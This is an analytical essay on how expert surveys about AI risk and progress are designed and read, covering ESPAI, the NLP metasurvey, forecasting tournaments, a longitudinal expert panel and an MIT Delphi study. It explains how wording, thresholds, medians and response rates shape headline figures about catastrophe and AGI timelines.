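The 86% for false information and the median of 5% for extinction can't be ranked against each other, because one is a share of people and the other is a probability. The gap between them therefore doesn't show that researchers worry far more about false information.

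A respondent who gives extinction a 5% chance and says false information deserves substantial concern could be more worried about either one. A 5% chance of losing all eight billion people alive amounts to 400 million expected deaths, and she may well find that more worrying than fake videos. Or she may care more about the fake videos because they are already affecting elections.

The 86% is also hard to compare with a threshold share, such as the 38% who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. Both are shares of respondents, but nobody has shown that a 10% chance of extinction and "substantial concern" are equally demanding thresholds. Someone who gives extinction a 2% chance could find that extremely concerning. The time periods also differ, since the ratings cover thirty years while the extinction questions cover either a century or all of the future.

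Surveyors could add human extinction as a twelfth scenario. Readers could then compare how much concern respondents think it and the other scenarios deserve, but they still wouldn't know how likely respondents think each one is.

### Agreeing that a catastrophe is "plausible"

Another method is to give people a statement and ask whether they agree. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) used it with researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. The paper reports the results of the NLP Community Metasurvey, which was answered by 327 people who had written at least two papers for the field's main venues in the previous three years.

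Thirty-six per cent of respondents agreed with a statement calling it "plausible" that an AI system's decisions could lead this century to a catastrophe "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war".

Answers depend on how people understand "plausible". Suppose one researcher calls anything with at least a 1% chance plausible, and another requires 20%. If the first puts the risk of catastrophe at 2%, she agrees with the statement. If the second puts it at 10%, he disagrees, although he thinks a catastrophe is five times as likely as she does. The 36% who agreed therefore can't be translated into a particular probability of catastrophe. The figure's closeness to ESPAI's 38% is a coincidence and shouldn't count as confirmation.

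The NLP statement also describes a different event. Its threshold is an all-out nuclear war, which might leave billions of people alive, so it covers disasters well short of extinction. But it only covers disasters that result from an AI system's decisions, which seems to exclude an attack by a terrorist who uses AI as a tool.

The answer options also affect the figure. Respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree. There was no neutral option, and respondents were instructed to choose a "weakly" answer even if they leaned only slightly to one side. The 36% includes everyone who weakly agreed, and it is calculated without those who called the question ill-posed, felt insufficiently informed or preferred not to answer. These made up less than 20% of responses to every question, so the share of all respondents who agreed at least weakly is between about 29% and 36%.

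Some respondents said that the comparison to nuclear war was too extreme and that they would have agreed with a milder statement. Michael and colleagues conclude that 36% probably understates how many researchers are seriously concerned about AI's negative effects. That seems fair, but "negative effects" covers a wider range of harms than the statement did. Other respondents objected that AI systems don't make decisions, because people choose the data, the design and the use. Someone who feels strongly about this might reject the statement while still fearing the disaster.

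Respondents may also agree or disagree with a statement partly to show which side they are on. Michael and colleagues suggest that answers to their survey reflect "something between objective beliefs and signaling behavior". A researcher who is tired of hearing about killer robots, for example, may disagree with a statement about AI risk partly for this reason. Asking for a probability at least makes him choose a number he can defend, though he may still be tempted to signal.

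The sample is another reason for caution. Besides sending emails, the surveyors advertised openly, and 37% of respondents had heard about the survey on Twitter. Americans made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of the members of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main society.

### Predicting colleagues' answers

Respondents to the metasurvey also had to predict what percentage of their colleagues would agree with each statement. They chose one of five bands, from 0–20% to 80–100%, and the surveyors treated each choice as the middle of its band. The average is the level of agreement the field expects, which the surveyors could compare with the actual level.

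The biggest gap between predicted and actual agreement was on the claim that larger versions of existing methods would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP. Respondents expected 47% to agree, but only 17% did. They underestimated how many of their colleagues thought future NLP research would be good for the world on balance. Eighty-seven per cent agreed, over 15 points more than predicted.

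Such errors matter because people act on them. Michael and colleagues give the example of a young researcher who avoids an important topic because she wrongly thinks her colleagues don't value it. The same could happen with catastrophic risk if many researchers were worried but each believed that hardly anyone else was.

The method also partly gets around vague wording. If people read "plausible" differently, the percentage who agree is hard to interpret. Michael and colleagues argue that the vagueness equally affects respondents' predictions of that percentage, so comparing the predicted and actual figures is still meaningful. This is mostly right, unless people assume that their colleagues read the word differently from them.

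The bands create a smaller problem, because respondents who don't know the answer will probably choose the middle one, which pulls the average towards 50%. This can't easily explain the largest gap, though. If half the respondents had chosen the correct band and the other half the middle one, the average would have been 30%, well below 47%.

ESPAI has a weaker version of this question. In 2023, 671 people said how much they thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI. Of these, 44% said "not much", 46% said "a moderate amount" and 10% said "a lot". They didn't have to say what they thought the typical date was, so nobody can check whether they were right.

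### How the statements turned into headlines

*Survey of NLP Researchers*, a forum post by one of the metasurvey's organisers, has the heading "NLP is on a path to AGI" (artificial general intelligence). The result below it is that 58% thought understanding AGI's possible development, benefits and risks should be a significant priority for the field. Someone can agree with that without thinking NLP is on such a path, perhaps because they want to find out whether it is. The post's title also includes "major catastrophe plausible", though 64% of those who took a side disagreed.

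IFLScience went further and attributed the survey's findings to "AI researchers" in general. It also quoted the finding that 23% of respondents agreed both that NLP's future impact would be good and that a catastrophe was plausible, but it swapped the two statements' reference numbers. The 23% is still correct because it counts people who agreed with both statements. But a reader who looked up the results using the swapped numbers would think 87% agreed that a catastrophe was plausible, when the real figure is 36%.

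### More priority for safety research

In 2023, 70% of the 1,329 ESPAI respondents who got the question said society should prioritize AI safety research more than it did then. The question defined this research as any AI-related work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems rather than making them more capable.

Grace and colleagues list the four examples of safety research that all these respondents saw: making machine-learning algorithms easier for people to understand, studying long-term risks to humanity's existence, formal verification (proving mathematically that a system behaves as specified) and policy research on how the public can benefit most from AI. A researcher who only wants better tools for inspecting algorithms and one who is very worried about extinction can both answer "more". The 70% is therefore good evidence of support for safety research in this broad sense,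 but it doesn't show how many respondents want more work on extinction risk.

Half the respondents saw a fifth example, about bias. Adding it hardly changed the answers, perhaps because the definition was already broad enough to include bias. With about 660 people in each group, a true difference of more than about 0.14 standard deviations is unlikely, and even that would be small. A stronger test would give one group only the example about existential risk and another group only the example about bias.

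Comparisons over time also need care. The share of respondents who wanted safety research to have more priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. The first increase is far too large for chance to explain, but the second is well within sampling error. Each answer is also relative to how much priority safety research had at the time. A person who thinks a tenth of AI research should be about safety will answer "more" when the actual share is 2% and "about the same" when it reaches 10%, without changing her mind. If society gave safety research more priority in 2023 than in 2016, as seems likely, the rise from 49% to 70% may understate how much opinion changed.

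The question also doesn't mention trade-offs. People readily say society should do more about a good cause when nobody asks them what it should do less of. A surveyor could instead ask how much of every $100 spent on AI research should go to safety. The answers would show whether "more" means $3 or $30, and they would depend less on current spending.

### An important problem for later

Another set of ESPAI questions begins with an argument from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. He warns that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". For example, a system told to reduce reported crime might make crimes harder to report.

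In 2023, 41% of those asked called this a "very important problem" and 13% put it among the most important in the field. Most also thought it was harder than other AI problems, with 36% answering "harder" and 21% "much harder". But they did not generally rate it as more valuable to work on today than other problems.

These answers are compatible because the value of working on a problem now depends on both its importance and how much the work is likely to achieve. A researcher might think Russell's problem is three times as important as her own, but that a year's work on it today is only a third as likely to help, perhaps because she expects the work to become easier once the advanced systems exist. She would then rate work on the two problems as equally valuable.

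People can easily call a problem important, so asking them to compare it with other problems probably shows their real priorities somewhat better than asking about it alone. But the comparison has its own bias, because most respondents work on those other problems and have good reason to think them worthwhile.

The preprint called Russell's concern "the alignment problem", while the published version calls it "a key concern with highly advanced AI". The later name is less likely to mislead, because some people use "alignment" for making today's chatbots polite and helpful, and they could misread a headline saying that researchers consider alignment important.

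### Misunderstandings and the pace of progress

ESPAI also asked how far people's concerns about future risks from AI are due to misunderstandings of AI research. Of 671 respondents in 2023, 11% said "almost entirely" and 44% "to a large extent". Only 16% thought misunderstandings played little or no part. In 2022, 59% chose one of the first two answers.

The question doesn't specify whose concerns it means or which ones, so the answers may not mean that respondents think the concerns are mistaken. Grace and colleagues think the answers may reflect a view that the general public misunderstands AI. A respondent could think that most people get their fears from films and still believe there are better reasons to be afraid.

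Many respondents must in fact combine concern with this view. If 70% want more safety research and 55% put people's concerns largely or almost entirely down to misunderstandings, then at least 25% hold both opinions, because the two shares add up to 125%. (The two questions went to different random groups, so this assumes that both groups represent the respondents as a whole.)

Another question was about which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity's future.

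| Preferred pace | Share |
|---|---|
| Much faster | 15.6% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Much slower | 4.8% |

Respondents had to assume that any change in pace would affect all projects equally. Someone may favour a general slowdown but oppose one that only her own country observes, so the answers can't show how many would support a one-sided slowdown. They also don't measure support for a complete halt, which wasn't among the options.

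### One researcher, opposite headlines

Suppose Lena, an AI researcher, expects HLMI in about forty years. She says false information deserves extreme concern because she sees it every day. She agrees that a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war is plausible, by which she means a chance of perhaps 3%. She wants more safety research, mainly to help people understand what AI systems are doing. She calls Russell's problem very important but thinks researchers can't do much about it until more advanced systems exist. She believes most public fear comes from films, and she wants AI to advance somewhat faster because her mother has a disease it might help cure.

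These views don't contradict one another. Yet a journalist could accurately quote Lena either as a scientist who thinks AI could cause a disaster on the scale of nuclear war, or as one who blames fear of AI on misunderstandings and wants faster progress.

The same can happen with the survey results.

| Subject | Alarming headline | Reassuring headline |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe this century | Over a third of NLP researchers find a disaster as bad as nuclear war plausible | Nearly two thirds don't |
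| Safety | 70% want more priority for safety research | 55% say concerns about AI are largely due to misunderstandings |
| Russell's problem | Most call it very important or even more than that | Researchers don't generally rate it as more valuable to work on now |
| Pace | 62% don't want faster progress | 65% don't want slower progress |

Both headlines about the pace of progress count the 27% who prefer the current speed. Printing the shares for all five answers would take one more line and prevent either impression.

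### Asking about levels of harm

Surveyors can avoid some of these problems by asking about likelihood and severity separately. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports an expert survey that did so, apparently the 2026 Delphi study with 272 experts. For each risk, the experts gave a probability distribution covering 2025 to 2030, assuming that organisations and governments would continue their existing practices and take no extra measures against AI risks.

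A simplified version with invented levels shows how this would separate Hana from Ivan.

| Worst harm from AI-assisted viruses | Hana | Ivan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 99% |
| Up to 1,000 deaths | 90% | 0% |
| More than a million deaths | 0% | 1% |

These are clearly different opinions. But the format takes longer, and using it to ask about many risks would tire respondents more than checkboxes would.

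A survey's definition of catastrophe also needs sensible thresholds. MIT counts a million deaths, $100 billion in damage, or the collapse of democratic norms or privacy as catastrophic. Even at $1 million per life, a million deaths amount to $1 trillion, ten times the financial threshold. When two experts give the same probability of catastrophe, one may therefore be thinking of an expensive computer failure and the other of a pandemic.

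The experts judged dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics and weaponisation the most severe risks. False information, which came first in ESPAI's ratings, isn't among them. The two surveys asked different people about different lists of risks, so their results don't contradict each other, but the difference is what one would expect if dangers were rated higher in ESPAI partly because they are common.

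Surveyors can also ask about checkable events instead of levels of concern. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes questions about financial losses from cybercrime, democratic backsliding in the ten largest economies and a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. An answer about cybercrime losses can eventually be compared with the actual losses, unlike a rating of "substantial concern" about dangerous groups.

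This precision isn't possible for every danger, because some don't produce a figure that anyone can look up. One of ESPAI's eleven scenarios was that people would struggle to find meaning once machines did nearly all the work. A forecaster could predict the rate of depression or the number of people in voluntary work, but neither quite measures whether people find their lives meaningful. For a danger like that, a rating of concern may be the best measure available, especially if the surveyor also asks each person whether the rating reflects how likely the danger is or how bad it would be.

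## Using a standing panel or several rounds

Most people who take ESPAI answer it once and alone, and their payment doesn't depend on whether their forecasts come true. Other surveyors return to the same people, show them one another's reasons, or pay more to those who forecast accurately. Returning to the same people lets a surveyor tell whether results changed because people changed their minds or because different people answered, and reading other people's reasons may help respondents correct mistakes. But these designs take much more of people's time, so fewer take part, and respondents who see other answers may copy them.

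| Design | Experts | How often they answer | See others' reasons? | Paid for accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, 2023 | 2,778 | Once | No | No |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | 89 | Four stages in about four months | Yes | Yes |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, from 2025 | 339 | About once a month | Only in published results | Yes |
| MIT Delphi study, 2025 | 272 | Three rounds | Yes, without names | None reported |

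### Four months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various threats to humanity, only some of whom specialised in AI. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that the institute rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, the hope was that combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill would produce numbers both groups could accept.

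*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023) reports "minimal convergence of beliefs" between experts and superforecasters after months of debate and millions of words, with the largest disagreement about AI. The median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters, an eightfold gap. If the two groups had met halfway, measured as a ratio, both medians would have been about 1.1%.

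When two groups disagree in a one-off survey, it may be only because one hasn't heard the other's arguments. In this study, both groups had months to read the arguments and a financial reason to persuade each other, so unfamiliarity can't explain much of the gap.

The participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be. One explanation is that people look for evidence that supports their views when no result will soon prove them wrong. But the forecasts could also be consistent, since someone may believe that AI is fairly safe until 2030 and very dangerous once it is much more capable.

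### Scoring forecasts

To reward accuracy, the organisers need a scoring rule that gives people no reason to exaggerate. A common one is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a person believes the probability is *p* but writes *r*, the score they should expect is

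*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The last part doesn't depend on what they write, so they get the best expected score by making *r* equal to *p*. Someone who believes 30% and writes 30% expects a score of 0.21. If they write 60% to sound more alarming, they expect 0.30, which is worse. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

Outcomes were known for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, so their record gives little reason to prefer either the experts' 3% or the superforecasters' 0.38%.

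The superforecasters did look worse on AI. According to a machine-written summary in Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, they gave an average probability of 9.7% to AI advances that later happened, while the experts gave 24.6%. For these advances, a forecast of 9.7% has a Brier score of 0.82, where lower is better, while 24.6% scores 0.57 and 50% scores 0.25. But the comparison covers only advances that happened, so it favours anyone who gives high probabilities to everything. Someone who underestimates how fast AI will improve also doesn't necessarily underestimate the chance that it will kill everyone.

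Scoring can't settle the question about extinction itself. If the true probability were 0.38%, someone who wrote 3% would score on average only 0.0007 worse than someone who wrote 0.38%. The prize also couldn't reward anyone for correctly predicting extinction, since no one would be alive to receive it.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) therefore proposes adding a measure of how well forecasters predict one another's judgements. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested a version called reciprocal scoring. Forecasters randomly assigned to predict other forecasters' answers were as accurate as those scored on real outcomes, and both groups did better than a control group that expected neither kind of score.

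The method lets organisers pay people now for forecasts about 2100, but it also gives them a reason to conform. A forecaster who expects the others to say 3%, but has good grounds for thinking the right answer is 20%, will earn the most by writing 3%. The method works best when the other forecasters are trying to find the truth and don't all share the same mistake.

### Recruiting people who will keep answering

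The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel began in June 2025, and its organisers plan to survey members about once a month for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes how the organisers recruited computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers. For example, they found computer scientists through citation counts and highly rated conference papers, and people in industry through their work on leading models or at well-funded AI companies. They also invited people from TIME magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI and let invitees recommend others.

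Of the 4,013 people on the full recruitment lists for the four groups, 280 (7%) completed at least one of the first three surveys. The share was 11% among policy researchers and 3.5% among people in industry. The overall rate is about half of ESPAI's response rate in 2023. Recommendations and other sources brought the number of experts to 339. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

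The response rate is likely to be low when people are invited to commit for years. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, compared with an estimated 16 minutes for ESPAI. Experts get $2,000 for a full year, or about $167 a survey, and can win prizes for accuracy.

The experts who joined differed from those invited. Ties to effective altruism were twice as common among respondents (28%) as among those invited (14%). The movement tries to direct resources to where they will do the most good and has funded much work on AI risk. Staff of top AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of respondents.

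The organisers corrected for this by raking, a method that adjusts how much each person's answers count until the sample matches the recruitment lists on several characteristics. In the first wave, raking reduced the weight of people with ties to effective altruism to 12% of the total and raised the weight of laboratory staff to 16%. The main results hardly changed. This is evidence that the panel's obvious imbalances have little effect on its forecasts, but only if the laboratory staff who joined think like those who declined.

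### Dropout and changes of mind

The number of experts who completed the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, but by only another 4% between the second and third. This slowing of dropout is a common advantage of a standing panel, since people who dislike the work tend to leave early.

Dropout can look like a change of opinion, as can a change in who is invited. If the people who leave gave lower estimates than those who stay, the average rises even though nobody has changed their mind.

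The solution is to compare only people who answered both times. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the first wave about how much AI will have affected society by 2040, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The question used a ten-point scale on which 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. The experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

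Asking the same people also makes small changes easier to detect. If answers have a standard deviation of *σ* and each person's two answers have a correlation of *ρ*, the standard error of the average change among *n* people is

*σ*√(2(1 − *ρ*) / *n*)

With two separate samples of *n* people, *ρ* is zero. Suppose *σ* is 1 point, *ρ* is 0.7 and *n* is 200. The standard error is then 0.055 for a panel and 0.10 for two separate samples. A rise of 0.20 would be more than three and a half standard errors in the panel, but only two in the separate samples.

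Individual forecasts also moved in both directions, which the averages don't show. While 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, 15% raised theirs by more than a point and 11% lowered theirs by more than that. Some of this movement is probably noise, because people seldom answer a question like this exactly the same way twice. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that a repeated panel may help separate real changes of mind from noise. The organisers could measure the noise by asking a random part of the panel the same question again after a week, before much had happened in AI.

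### Questions with checkable answers

For most of the panel's questions, the organisers say in advance how they will decide the answer. They also supply background figures, and often ask each panelist for three numbers that they think the result has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below.

One such forecast already looks too low. The experts' median forecast was that AI would manage software tasks 3.4 hours long by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours. The survey opened on 20 April, and on 8 May, three days before it closed, the research group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new model. Most of the increase that experts expected by December had therefore happened within three weeks of the survey's opening.

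Background figures can help people who don't know a subject, but they can also influence their answers. The panel asked what share of American working hours generative AI would assist in 2030, and told respondents that the latest figure was 2%. The median expert forecast was 18%. The source of the 2% figure later published a revised range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. Someone who reached 18% by multiplying 2% by nine would have answered 37% if given the midpoint instead.

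Precise wording doesn't always work either. The organisers dropped a question about AI in school lessons because so many people had misunderstood it.

### Predicting how a panel will vote

A question in the first wave that caused more trouble described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow version, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can unload a dishwasher in some homes. In the rapid version, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and develops new cures for cancer by itself.

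Panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each version, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. They didn't estimate how likely each version was. The average expert predicted 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow, which leaves 49% for moderate.

But the November 2025 report said the average expert saw a "23% chance" of a world most like the rapid version. It also described the 28% as the chance that progress would "plateau at close-to-current levels".

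*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, a forum post from the same month, criticises the choice of versions. It argues that even the slow version describes something close to AGI, and that respondents had no option for a future in which AI hardly improves. The author worried that starting so high would make people expect more progress than they otherwise would.

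One of the report's authors replied that panelists were choosing the *best match*, so "slow" also covered anything slower. Other questions allowed for much less progress, and more options would have made the survey longer. Some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow version. The author added that staff posts on the forum were not the institute's official position.

The reply shows that a panelist who expected stagnation had an answer to choose, but it doesn't address the worry about influence. It also leaves the 28% hard to interpret, because it combines people who expect almost no progress with people who expect robots in kitchens. The word "plateau" described only the first group. The institute could test the effect by giving a random half of the panel a fourth option in which AI stays roughly as capable as in 2025.

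The critic's other objection was that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. Suppose Noor thinks there is a 10% chance of spectacular progress, after which 95% of the panel would choose "rapid". Otherwise she expects 15% to choose it. Her average expectation is

0.10 × 95% + 0.90 × 15% = 23%

Omar is certain that progress will be moderate, but he expects 23% of the panel to overestimate it and choose "rapid". Noor also answers 23%, but she gives spectacular progress a 10% chance.

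The predicted share would equal the probability if the panel were sure to vote unanimously, because the share would then be either 0% or 100%. A unanimous vote is unlikely, since the members already disagree about whether AI has reached the slow version. Noor's best answer also depends on how the institute scores it. It is her average, 23%, if the institute uses squared error, and her median, 15%, if it uses absolute error.

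The report's author defended using probabilities by citing research on asking forecasters to predict one another's forecasts, including work on reciprocal scoring. That research supports paying people for such predictions. But predicting other people's votes produces a number of votes, rather than the probability that comes from predicting their *probabilities*. One of the panel's forecasters admitted on the forum that he had described the question wrongly, which suggests that the wording confused even people who had answered it.

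The institute agreed to say that the figures referred to the best match, and by 2 December 2025 it had also addressed the objection about votes. The revised wording is clumsier but describes what people were asked. The report now says the average expert thinks that 23% of panelists will say the state of AI most closely matches the rapid version.

### AGI by 2050, if at all

The spring 2026 wave improved the question about AGI by asking for the probability that more than half of the panelists would agree, before 2100, that AGI existed. It then asked in what year this would happen, assuming it did. The first answer is a real probability because a majority will either agree by then or not.

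The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It could cost no more than five times as much as human labour. (A footnote to the institute's summary mentions "the top human performance" instead, which is a higher standard.)

The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority would agree before 2100. Assuming they did, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

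Someone who gave the median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 50%, or 40%, so it would be wrong to report that experts see an even chance by then. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (50/80). If the conditional probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, that happens in about 2057.

The answer also depends on who is on the panel in 2050. The institute has promised three years of surveys. If the panel still exists in 2050, the institute may well have replaced most of its members.

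That spring, the institute also asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. Insider.gr, reporting on a Bloomberg article, gives the median answers.

| By the end of | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 2050 | 2% | 0.88% |
| 2100 | 5% | 2.4% |

Both groups' estimates roughly doubled when told to assume rapid AI progress. The experts' median estimate for 2100 is about twice the superforecasters', a much smaller ratio than in the tournament. The smaller ratio doesn't show that the groups have moved closer, because the tournament figures were for extinction and came from different experts.

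Anyone can check the 2030 answers, but if there is no catastrophe, the two groups' scores will be almost identical.

### Three rounds at MIT

The experts in the MIT study answered in three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, and could explain their answers. Before the second and third rounds, the researchers showed them charts of everyone's answers and the anonymized comments. The researchers also filled in each expert's previous answers for them to revise, which saved time but made it easy to leave an answer unchanged.

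Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. Experts rated the severity only of risks they knew about, so each risk received between 34 and 163 ratings. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that people may be especially worried about risks in their own specialism, and that those who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than other experts.

The study counts a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after their pilot showed that some risks already cost more than that each year. The level below still stops at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion doesn't fit either level.

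On average, the experts gave AI systems with dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody took extra precautions. When they assumed practical, cost-effective precautions, the figure fell to 12%.

Neither number is comparable to an estimate of extinction risk. Extinction would kill about 8,000 times as many people as the study's threshold of a million deaths, and a financial loss of $100 billion needn't kill anyone. Treating the figures as estimates of the same event would make the risk by 2030 seven times the 3% that AI experts in the tournament gave for extinction by 2100. The researchers warn against comparing their results with those of the tournament, where a catastrophe meant about 800 million deaths and the estimates for 2030 were between 0.01% and 0.35%. Yet they write in their introduction that forecasters in the tournament put the chance of extinction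 from AI at roughly 3%, without mentioning the superforecasters' 0.38%.

Adding up the study's 24 risks also wouldn't give the overall chance of catastrophe. Eighteen of them had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If each of those 18 had exactly a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If they all described the same event, it would be 10%. The researchers didn't ask for the combined probability, and they think the risks are probably correlated.

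### Learning or copying

When people's answers move closer together between rounds, they may have learned something from one another, or they may just dislike being far from the group. Suppose five experts give 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40%. They see a chart of the answers, nobody offers any arguments, and each expert moves halfway to the median, giving 6, 7.5, 10, 15 and 25%. The range has halved and the median is still 10%, but the mean has fallen from 15.4% to 12.7%.

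Keeping answers anonymous, as the MIT researchers did, at least prevents people from deferring to a famous name. To test whether experts are learning from each other's arguments or copying each other's answers, a surveyor could show a random half of them only the written reasons and the other half only the chart. If the chart group changed their answers as much as the other group did, the arguments probably weren't what changed people's minds.

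Copying doesn't seem to have dominated the results of either study. After three rounds, the MIT experts still disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophes were, and the estimates of the tournament's two groups stayed far apart. But large disagreements can survive even if many people copy a little, so this is only weak evidence that copying had a small effect.

Repeated surveys also change panelists in more useful ways. At 44 minutes a month, a panelist spends almost nine hours a year thinking about forecasts and can see how earlier ones turned out. That experience may make the panelist's forecasts more accurate but less typical of researchers without it. ESPAI's larger sample and simpler invitation rule make it better for estimating how many researchers hold a view, while a panel is better for finding out who changed their mind and whose forecasts came true.

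A surveyor could combine the two by inviting a random group of ESPAI respondents to join a panel, then asking some of the same questions each year of people who had never been on it. With 300 panelists and 300 newcomers, the standard error of the difference between two shares near 50% would be about 4 points. A gap of more than 8 points would suggest that the panel's views no longer match the field's, either because its members have learned something or because members with different views have left.

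## Comparing surveys and reading a headline figure

In 2016 the averaged forecasts in ESPAI gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2061, and in December 2024 they gave it a 50% chance by 2042. Researchers may have changed their minds, but the date could also have moved because the surveyors asked a different question, invited different people, got replies from a different part of the same population or combined the answers differently. A small difference may also be due to chance.

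Asking the same people twice removes most of these doubts. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues resurveyed people who had taken the 2016 survey. Among those who replied, the date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was so small that the change could be random. Researchers invited for the first time gave 2060, though for a slightly different milestone. A reader who compared only the 2016 sample with these new respondents would have seen no change.

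### The four rounds of ESPAI

ESPAI is the best series available because AI Impacts has kept nearly all its questions the same. The table gives the year by which the averaged forecast reached 50% and the answers to the general question about an extinction-level outcome. Portfolio reports the figures for 2024.

| Round | HLMI | FAOL | Extinction-level outcome, median | Extinction-level outcome, mean |
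|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | not asked | not asked |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 5% | 15.7% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 5% | 16.2% |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 10% | 18.3% |

Other publications give slightly different dates. Portfolio gives 2059 for HLMI in the 2022 round, while Grace and colleagues give 2060. The one-year difference doesn't matter unless a writer takes one date from each publication and reports the difference as news.

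Between 2016 and 2022 the HLMI date hardly changed, but the FAOL date moved 26 years further into the future. Someone who followed only FAOL would have concluded that researchers were becoming more sceptical. Since 2022 both dates have moved earlier, which makes a real change of opinion more likely than if only one had.

Portfolio also points out that the wait for HLMI shrank from 45 years to 18. That is correct, but eight of those 27 years passed between the two surveys, so the forecast date moved by 19 years.

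Mixing two kinds of median can hide a change completely. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the median answer for an even chance of FAOL is 100 years, which from 2016 means 2116. The averaged curve from the 2023 round also gives 2116, so comparing the two suggests that the forecast did not change in seven years. The averaged curve actually moved from 2138 to 2116, and the median answer moved by about the same amount, from 2116 to 2093 (70 years from 2023).

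### A median that doubled

The median for the general extinction question rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but the other statistics changed much less. A newspaper that looked only at the median could report that researchers' estimate of the danger had doubled in fourteen months.

| Statistic | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General version, median | 5% | 10% |
| General version, mean | 16.2% | 18.3% |
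| Three direct versions combined, mean | 16.6% | 18.2% |
| Three direct versions combined, share giving at least 10% | 47% | 51% |

The combined figures come from 2,637 answers in 2023 and 1,489 in 2024. They are comparable only if AI Impacts split respondents among the three versions in similar proportions both years, but a moderate difference would hardly matter. If it had split the 2023 respondents equally, the combined share would have been 46%.

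The median jumped so far because people tend to answer in round numbers. Few answer 7% or 8%, and someone who moves up from 5% will usually go straight to 10%. In 2023, 47% of the people who saw the general version answered 10% or more, so another three in a hundred would have been enough to double the median from 5% to 10%. The quartiles that Hanania quotes for 2024 are also round numbers (1%, 10% and 25%).

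The rise from 47% to 51% still needs an explanation, because its standard error is 1.6 points and chance alone would seldom produce a gap of 4 points. The evidence from the means is weaker because the combined mean rose by only about two standard errors, or 1.6 points.

A change in the sample is an unlikely cause. The surveyors used the same six venues in both rounds and removed the people they had invited by mistake. The mix of authors may have shifted, which could matter because respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave higher estimates in 2023. But if 55% of this group and 43% of everyone else would give at least 10%, the group's share of the sample would have to grow by 33 percentage points, say from 40% to 73%, to raise the total by 4 points. Growth that large is very unlikely in a year.

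The lower response rate is harder to dismiss. About 10% of those invited replied in 2024, compared with 15% in 2023. Suppose that 47% of the people invited would have given at least 10% in both years, and that in 2023 they were as likely to reply as the others. If 10.8% of them and 9.2% of the others replied in 2024, the survey would show 51% even if nobody had changed their mind. No surveyor could notice such a small difference in willingness to reply.

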